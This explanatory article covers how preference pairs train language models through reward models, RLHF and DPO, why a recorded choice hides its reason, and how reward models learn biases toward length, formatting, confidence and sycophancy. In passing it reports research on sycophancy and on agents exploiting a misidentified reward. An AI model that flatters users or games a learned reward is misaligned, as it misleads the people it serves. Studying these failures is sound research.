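# Teaching language models human preferences from preference pairs: why the pairs are ambiguous and what richer feedback can add

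## What is a preference pair, and how does it train a language model?

A large language model gains its general abilities by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. People with very different aims and skills wrote that text, so prediction alone does not settle which of many possible answers the model should give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

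Developers therefore add further stages of training, together called post-training, which often use preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator who makes the choice may be a person or another AI model.

### Collecting a pair

Developers usually start collecting pairs with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. They give the model a prompt and have it generate two answers, which differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes. Suppose the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Answer A says yes, and advises the user to cool the rice quickly, freeze it in portions and reheat it until it steams. Answer B explains at length what cold does to starch but doesn't cover storage. The annotator picks A, and this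 comparison becomes one entry in the dataset.

Answer A is more practical than answer B, and it is also shorter. Any property in which answers can differ is a feature. If the annotator chose A only for its practical advice, its brevity was incidental. If this happens often enough across a dataset, brevity becomes a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with being chosen although the annotator does not care about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for hand-written reward functions, which can reward behavior that usually accompanies the real goal but has no value in itself.

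People often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give as the main attraction of learning from comparisons in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* An annotator who scores answers has to settle on a scale and keep to it over thousands of answers, and one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. Comparing two answers requires no scale, and it is also often easier than writing an expert answer. However, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that relative judgments come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute judgments, which are harder to collect.

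### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the difference is 0 and the annotator picks A with probability 0.50. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of −3 and −4. A high score therefore does not by itself mean a good answer.

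Real choices may violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting Bradley–Terry to such data still yields the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the observed ones.

A reward model estimates the scores. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training follows from the formula by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. If the annotator chose A over B, the probability of that record is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The probability of the whole dataset is the product of such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximizing into minimizing. For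 each pair this gives

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which training averages over all pairs. The table works this out for the three differences above, with natural logarithms for the loss.

| r(A) − r(B) | Probability of choosing A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B | Average information in the choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
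| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |

If the reward model scores answer A two points above the other answer, the loss is small when the annotator also preferred A and large when the annotator preferred the other. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the predicted order was most wrong.

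The last column concerns how much information a single choice can provide. A bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the probability of choosing A is p, the average information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An easy comparison therefore provides less information than a close one. A mark on a ten-point scale could carry up to 3.3 bits. A hundred thousand comparisons hold at most 100,000 bits of human judgment, or about 12.5 kilobytes. This limit applies to what the annotator adds, not to the text of the answers, which is far larger. The one bit from each choice has to hold any information about why the annotator chose A, how good A was, how much better it was than the other answer, and by whose standard.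 Whatever doesn't fit is not recorded.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers can then use the reward model to train the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from qualitative comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Researchers later applied it to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarization and then for general assistants.

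The training maximizes the following quantity:

average score of the answers − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the language model under training and π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers that the earlier model wrote, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. It also keeps the language model from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

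RLHF works, but it is laborious. Developers have to train several models and generate fresh answers throughout.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any answer y to a given prompt, the best model assigns the probability

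π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, the best model takes the reference probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving the equation for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores. Since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one:

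DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

The ratio π(A)/π₀(A) shows how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and π(B)/π₀(B) shows the same for the rejected answer. The logarithm of each ratio, multiplied by β, serves as that answer's score. The smaller β is, the further the model must shift its probabilities to produce a given difference in score. The function σ converts the difference into the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A, and the negative logarithm makes the loss fall as that probability rises.

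At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the predicted probability is 0.50. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A while halving that of B. The difference is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the predicted probability rises to 0.53. For it to reach 0.88, the probability of A relative to that of B must grow by a factor of e^20, or roughly 485 million. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in an answer of 200 tokens, a rise of about 10 percent per token is enough.

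Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. But because the update acts on whole answers, training on the rice example makes the model more likely to give storage advice and also more likely to be brief.

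### Two meanings of "distilling"

Researchers use "distilling preferences" in two senses. In the first, training puts people's preferences into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. After RLHF or DPO, the developer could delete the dataset and the model would still behave as it learned to from people's choices.

In the other sense, the preferences belong to a large "teacher" model, and training passes them on to a smaller "student". The simplest way is to have the teacher choose between answers and train the student on its choices. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, object that this keeps only the order of the answers. A pair in which A is slightly more informative looks the same as a pair in which B is harmful. They trained the student to match the teacher's implied probabilities for every possible ranking of several answers. With a nine-billion-parameter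 teacher and a two-billion-parameter student, both from Google's Gemma 2 family, the student had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Training on the teacher's single best ranking gave 46.1 percent, and DPO gave 43.8. In the Llama 3 family the figures were 33.6, 32.7 and 31.4, so the extra information helped there too, but much less.

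A teacher's choices are one form of AI feedback, which is judgments made by a model instead of a person. Jiang and colleagues credit Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, with the first attempt to gather preferences about harmlessness this way. In that method, a language model compares answers using principles that people wrote. AI feedback is cheap and quick to scale, but the judge model can make factual errors.

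People can also give feedback in forms other than choices. Kaufmann and colleagues list corrections, numerical ratings, critiques, natural language and implicit feedback, which people give off without being asked. A multimodal teaching signal combines several kinds of feedback, such as a choice, a written reason and an edit. "Multimodal" here refers to the forms of feedback, and the model itself may handle only text.

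### How developers use pairs now

Post-training no longer relies on preference pairs alone. The clearest evidence comes from developers who publish their training recipes, and companies that don't may work differently.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers took each chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. Instead of having each pair judged, they assumed that the larger model generally does better. The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen one. Training the model further to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it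 to 72.9.

The everyday chat version of Olmo 3 adds AI feedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists its data as 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. When the developers switched to a better judge and better answer-writing models for the judged pairs, results at first got worse, probably because the two answers in a pair had become too alike. They fixed this by always including weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

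In the last training stage of *Olmo 3*, many rewards come from automatic checks. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code. Open-ended chat has no such check, so an AI judge gives a score between 0 and 1. In a single-run comparison, reinforcement learning still did better after DPO, with an average score of 74.1 against 71.9 without it.

Written rubrics, which list the criteria an answer should meet, are another source of scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) both use these scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning and, separately, to build pairs for DPO. To build a pair, *Rubrics from the Task* has the model write eight answers to an instruction, then takes the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It keeps the pair if their scores differ by more than 0.05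 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO loss does not use the size of this gap.

The chip company NVIDIA combines most of these sources in its Nemotron models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF on a mixture that includes public human-preference data, with a reward model that compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF follows training on automatically checkable tasks as a separate stage. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint stage that sends each answer to an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trains a specialist "alignment teacher", primarily by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model and scores it on separate rubrics, and the reward is the average of those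 scores. NVIDIA then distills this teacher, along with specialists in reasoning, vision and the use of software tools, into the single model it releases.

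## Why does a choice not reveal the reason for it?

In the rice example, the annotator may have chosen answer A for its practical advice, its brevity or both, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case.

### Three explanations for the same choices

Suppose that a reward model scores answers on two features only, whether they are correct and how long they are:

r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × extra length

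Suppose an answer's score is w₁ × correctness + w₂ × extra length, and training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂. Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and extra length is the number of words beyond some baseline, in hundreds. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the chosen one is 100 words longer. The two scores then differ by w₁ + w₂, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts each choice with probability σ(w₁ + w₂). Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same probability, 0.88.

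| Weights (w₁, w₂) | What raises the score | Probability of each recorded choice | Probability of preferring a short correct answer to a wrong one that is 100 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Correctness only | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | Length only | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | Both | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three reward models have the same loss, and more pairs of the same kind can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the correct answer is the shorter one, because the difference between the two answers' scores is then w₁ − w₂.

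Equal weights on correctness and length make 100 words of padding count as much as being right. A wrong answer with 300 extra words scores 3 and a short correct one scores 1, so the reward model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the wrong answer being preferred. RLHF with this reward model would encourage padding.

Many weights fit the annotators' choices equally well, so something else must determine which ones training produces. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps) raises each in proportion to how much the paired answers differ in that feature. When length is measured in hundreds of words, both differences are 1 and the weights stay equal. When it is measured in single words, the length difference is 100, and length accounts for nearly all of the model's preference. With the same annotator choices and the same fit to the data,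 the change of unit lowers the model's probability of preferring the short correct answer from 0.50 to 0.12.

A neural network has no explicit units of this kind, but it can compute some features more easily than others. Length and formatting are probably among the easiest. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) found that the signals behind biases toward such features are mainly in a reward model's early layers, which process the text first.

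### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any number of features, as long as the score is a weighted sum of them. Write w for the list of weights and d for the list of differences between answers A and B, one for each feature. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · d)

where w · d means multiplying each weight by its difference and adding up the results. Now change the weights by some list v. If v · d = 0 for every pair in the dataset, the new weights predict every choice exactly as the old ones did. In the example every d is (1, 1), so v can be (−1, 1). Adding it to (2, 0) gives (1, 1), and adding it again gives (0, 2).

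The data determine the weights only along directions in which the paired answers differ. To determine ten weights, a dataset needs ten lists of differences, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight can take any value. Weights that the data do not determine are called "non-identifiable".

Rewards that aren't weighted sums have the same problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. It adds that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use. For example, a reward function that favors length instead of correctness does no harm as long as the correct answers are also the long ones.

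The confusion starts to matter under distribution shift, when the features a model encounters, or the combinations they occur in, differ from those in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right. Agents trained on it could confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Researchers call this causal confusion because the agent relies on something that merely accompanied the real goal.

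Optimization can also cause the shift by itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that training an agent on a wrongly learned reward drove it away from the situations the reward model had learned from. The agent then earned high predicted rewards but low true ones. Irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation could all make the problem worse.

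### Does more data help?

Whether more data resolves the ambiguity depends on which pairs are added. A million more pairs in which the correct answer is always the longer one would determine w₁ + w₂ very precisely but leave w₁ − w₂ undetermined.

Suppose instead that the correct answer is the shorter one in half of the pairs, and that annotators care only about correctness, so they pick the correct answer 88 percent of the time whatever its length. Pairs with a longer correct answer give w₁ + w₂ = 2, and pairs with a shorter correct answer give w₁ − w₂ = 2. Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0 satisfy both equations, and more data makes the estimate of each weight more precise.

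Most real features probably fall between these extremes. If the correct answer is the shorter one in only 1 percent of 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the length weight (its typical error due to chance) is about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for an even split. The lopsided dataset would need roughly 250,000 pairs to reach the same precision as the even one. A developer may therefore gain more from pairs that differ in one feature at a time than from more of the usual pairs.

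Researchers disagree about how much a method can recover from ordinary pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate the text. Under their assumptions, they prove that the data are enough to identify the non-spurious variables, even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. In experiments on synthetic and real data, their method also produced more robust reward models.

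In contrast to Ng and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data cannot determine the reward, however large the sample, and that finding the real causes requires assumptions the data cannot justify. Both can be right, because Ng and colleagues' proof gets the missing information from its assumptions. It is still an open question whether real text satisfies those assumptions, and the recorded choices alone can't answer it.

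### A first look at real choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic applied nearly the same formula to human data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer the person had chosen from these features. Here this amounts to the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features as the score. It was right for 71.3 percent of pairs it had not been trained on. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) reached about 72 percent after training on the same data.

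No single feature of a response changed its probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. This is evidence that the data encourage sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. The data also favored truthful answers.

The ambiguity from the worked example appears in these results too. Two of the features were agreement with views the user had stated and agreement with views the user had only implied. Their estimated weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any two features, so a higher estimate for one tended to go with a lower estimate for the other. Sharma and colleagues judged that the separate estimates might be unreliable and reported only the combined effect, w₁ + w₂, which they knew better than either weight.

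"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's mistake to a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the endorsement 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95 percent may therefore reflect a preference for explanation and detail rather than for agreement.

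### What's in My Human Feedback?

Sharma and colleagues had to pick their 23 features in advance, so they could not discover a preference that nobody had thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a method that finds the features automatically in three steps.

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtracting one list from the other represents how the two answers differ. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. On average only four features may be active for a pair, which pushes each one towards a single recognizable difference.
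2. **Describe them in words.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed.
3. **Relate them to the choices.** A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning against another answer of the same length.

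The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that differ within pairs. The third step finds expressed preferences, the features that predict the choice. The distinction matters because if both answers in every pair are secular in outlook, or both are traditional, adding annotators can't reveal which outlook people prefer.

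The way developers generate the answers determines which preferences they can measure. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. The answers in Community Alignment came from a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in topic and content. Developers can check how the answers differ before they pay for any annotation.

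The study covered these two datasets and five others: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and LMArena, where members of the public vote between chatbots' answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results don't show how style competes with correctness.

The AUC measures how well the features predict choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model with three billion parameters reached 0.766. A few describable differences therefore account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The table gives some of the expressed preferences.

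| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
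| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences conflict across datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF favored answers that deflected unethical requests, while refusing was the most unpopular feature in LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the strongest LMArena cases and found answers that had rightly refused a toxic request but lost to answers that often contained unsafe content. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

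The examples suggest that annotators rejected responses that mentioned sustainability because the topic had little to do with what the users had asked. Their choices are easy to misread as a dislike of environmental concerns, although 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A sentence of explanation from each annotator might have made the reason clear. A reward model trained on the choices alone could learn to penalize any mention of the environment, even in answers to questions about it.

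Movva and colleagues then tested whether the refusal feature affects training. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which it was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

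This experiment shows that a small, identifiable group of pairs had taught the reward model to favor unsafe answers, but not why the voters chose as they did. The paper cautions that its features correlate with choices and may not cause them, even though they partly match the reasons some annotators wrote down. It adds that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the choice.

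### What reward models learn from the imbalance

Researchers can test what a reward model has learned by changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to tone that feature down, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair.

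The study tested four reward models trained on the same public data, along with commercial language models acting as judges. The models favored the exaggerated version in more than 60 percent of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. But a strong preference for a style is not always a mistake, since both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed in only about 15 percent of those cases.

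The training data are a likely source of a reward model's preference for features such as lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, a slight preference that corresponds to a Bradley–Terry weight of about 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, any positive weight gives the version with jargon the higher score. Counting wins therefore shows which feature a reward model favors but not how strongly. Even a slight preference can matter in RLHF, because training can add the favored feature to every answer.

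The study covered only single questions in English, and artificial rewrites may differ from the ways in which these features vary naturally.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the same tendency in tuned language models. They left Google's Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens interpretable features inside them. Training used UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. They then switched off the add-on's control over one group of features at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose.

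In the two-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.58 with all features switched on. Switching off the features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it to 2.63, while switching off those for style and formatting raised it to 5.12. Per feature, the effect was about 37 times as large for style and formatting. In the nine-billion-parameter model, it was about 6 times as large. Full fine-tuning may not rely on style to the same degree, because the add-on is an imperfect substitute for it. The add-on reduced the larger model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76 percent to zero, while the score after full fine-tuning was 78 percent.

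### Do newer reward models still have these biases?

Reward models' old preference for long answers has weakened and in some cases reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. For each grade-school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a correct answer, a padded version of it and a wrong answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the padded versions 477 and the wrong answers 184.

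An older reward model preferred the ordinary correct answer to the wrong one only slightly more often than chance, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. On the more varied questions of RewardBench 2, the leading model's scores still correlated with length, at 0.27 compared with 0.61 for the older model. Some of that correlation may be justified, because a longer answer can be more complete.

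Other biases have been more persistent. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and all five scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. Fein and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward model otherwise judged correctly. The models then gave the user's answer the higher score in 24 to 63 percent of cases, and the top-ranked model did so in 31 percent. Scores also depended slightly on which language model an answer sounded like, with an average correlation of about 0.1.

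Some tests use real answers to repeat the last column of the worked example, where style and quality favor different answers. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from one such test, RM-Bench (2025), in which many reward models scored close to chance in the hardest setting. The weights (1, 1) would also score close to chance. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) still lists length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy as features that reward models may favor.

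A good score on an ordinary benchmark does not rule these biases out, because the benchmark can contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for superficial features that separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length, formatting or similar traits, and they mostly marked rejected answers. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted almost perfectly which answers were chosen. A reward model could score points in both parts without judging the content.

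### Correcting one bias can feed another

Developers who know about a bias can try to correct for it, for example by taking points off for every extra word. Lamparth and colleagues tried this in RLHF with a language model of three billion parameters and a leading open reward model. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. RLHF without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused these changes.

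The weights suggest how this can happen. A length penalty removes the benefit of padding, but the reward model still scores confident-sounding answers higher. Leaving out words of doubt then raises the score in two ways, by making the answer shorter and more confident. Brevity itself may also have reduced accuracy somewhat on the trivia questions.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can shift it to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They prove that the usual test of a correction, which runs the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, can't detect this. A real improvement, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on that test, even if the true reward of every answer is known. To tell them apart, developers have to optimize a language model's answers against the corrected reward, then measure answer quality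 and the features they did not mean to change. Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, 12 measured an improvement in optimized answers, but none reported enough about the other features to rule out a substitution.

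## What does a choice leave out about quality, strength and disagreement?

A preference pair shows that an annotator chose answer A over answer B, but it doesn't show how good A is, how much better it is than B, or whether other annotators would have chosen it too. Knowing the annotator's reason would not settle these questions either. Researchers have mostly responded by changing the training objective, often using extra ratings from an AI judge.

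### Is the chosen answer good enough?

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which chosen answers tend to merit 8 out of 10 and rejected answers 6. If the language model being trained already writes answers worth 9, making the chosen answers more probable may make it worse. When strong models are trained on older public data, they often already write better answers than the chosen ones. In UltraFeedback, about 80 percent of the chosen answers came from models that ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the open model used in the paper's experiments.

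The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability has grown relative to the rejected answer's, so it doesn't determine whether the chosen answer becomes more probable. With β at 0.1, the three outcomes below have the same loss.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Probability of the rejected answer | Chosen relative to rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Halves | 4 times as high | 0.63 |
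| Rises eightfold | Doubles | 4 times as high | 0.63 |
| Falls to a quarter | Falls to a sixteenth | 4 times as high | 0.63 |

Training on a preference pair can make the chosen answer less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The same weights produce both answers, which often share many words, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found this effect. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the pair contains no information about whether those are good.

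Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets developers fix the direction. Write s for the score that DPO gives an answer, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which starts at 0. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two losses:

APO-zero loss = σ(s(rejected)) − σ(s(chosen))

APO-down loss = σ(s(chosen)) − σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was before training and the rejected one less probable. It suits pairs whose chosen answers are better than the model's own, while APO-down suits pairs whose chosen answers are worse. The first term of APO-down penalizes a high score for the chosen answer, and the second favors a wider gap between the two answers, as DPO does. At the start of training, these two effects on the chosen answer cancel, so only the rejected answer's probability falls. As the gap widens, the second term has less effect and the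 chosen answer's probability falls too, though by less than the rejected one's.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, where it scored 41.45 percent before training. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints (versions saved during training).

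| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback answers, mostly from weaker models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model's own answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| The model's own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of them (the CLAIR dataset) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |

The expected objective worked best in each case, and the choice of objective mattered most for the revised answers, which may be far better than anything the model writes itself. On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the scores of both answers, as APO-zero did, and later lowered them, as APO-down did.

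The score of the best of 18 checkpoints tends to overstate performance, because the checkpoint was chosen using the same benchmark. Averaged over all checkpoints, DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs lowered the model's score by 0.74 points, while APO-down raised it by 0.64. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, DPO raised the average score by 2.85 points and APO-down raised it by 3.52. APO-down did better on both versions, but whether DPO on weaker answers lowered the score depended on the questions.

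Developers have to pick one APO variant for a whole dataset, even though some of its chosen answers may be better than the model's own and others worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to pick the variant for each pair, but leave this to future work.

In *DPL* (diverse preference learning), Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) adjust the training for each pair using GPT-4's ratings of the UltraFeedback answers. They treat a score of 7 or more out of 10 as acceptable and a score below 4 as unacceptable. If both answers are acceptable, the model only learns to imitate the chosen one. If both are unacceptable, it only learns to avoid the rejected one. If one is acceptable and the other is unacceptable, it does both and also learns from the comparison. They report better results than with several other training objectives, including KTO, which learns from single answers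 labeled as desirable or undesirable.

Fixed thresholds still don't solve the original problem. DPL would count a chosen answer worth 8 as acceptable and train a model that already writes answers worth 9 to imitate it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make this objection to KTO, arguing that an answer that is a good example for a weak model can be a bad one for a stronger model.

### Can two weak answers teach a stronger model?

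*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports results that seem to contradict the warning about weak answers. The experiments used DPO to train the fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, on pairs written by smaller models. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen answers, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used strong models to produce much better chosen answers. When a Llama 3.2 model of the same size wrote them, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama model was worse at such problems than the model being trained.

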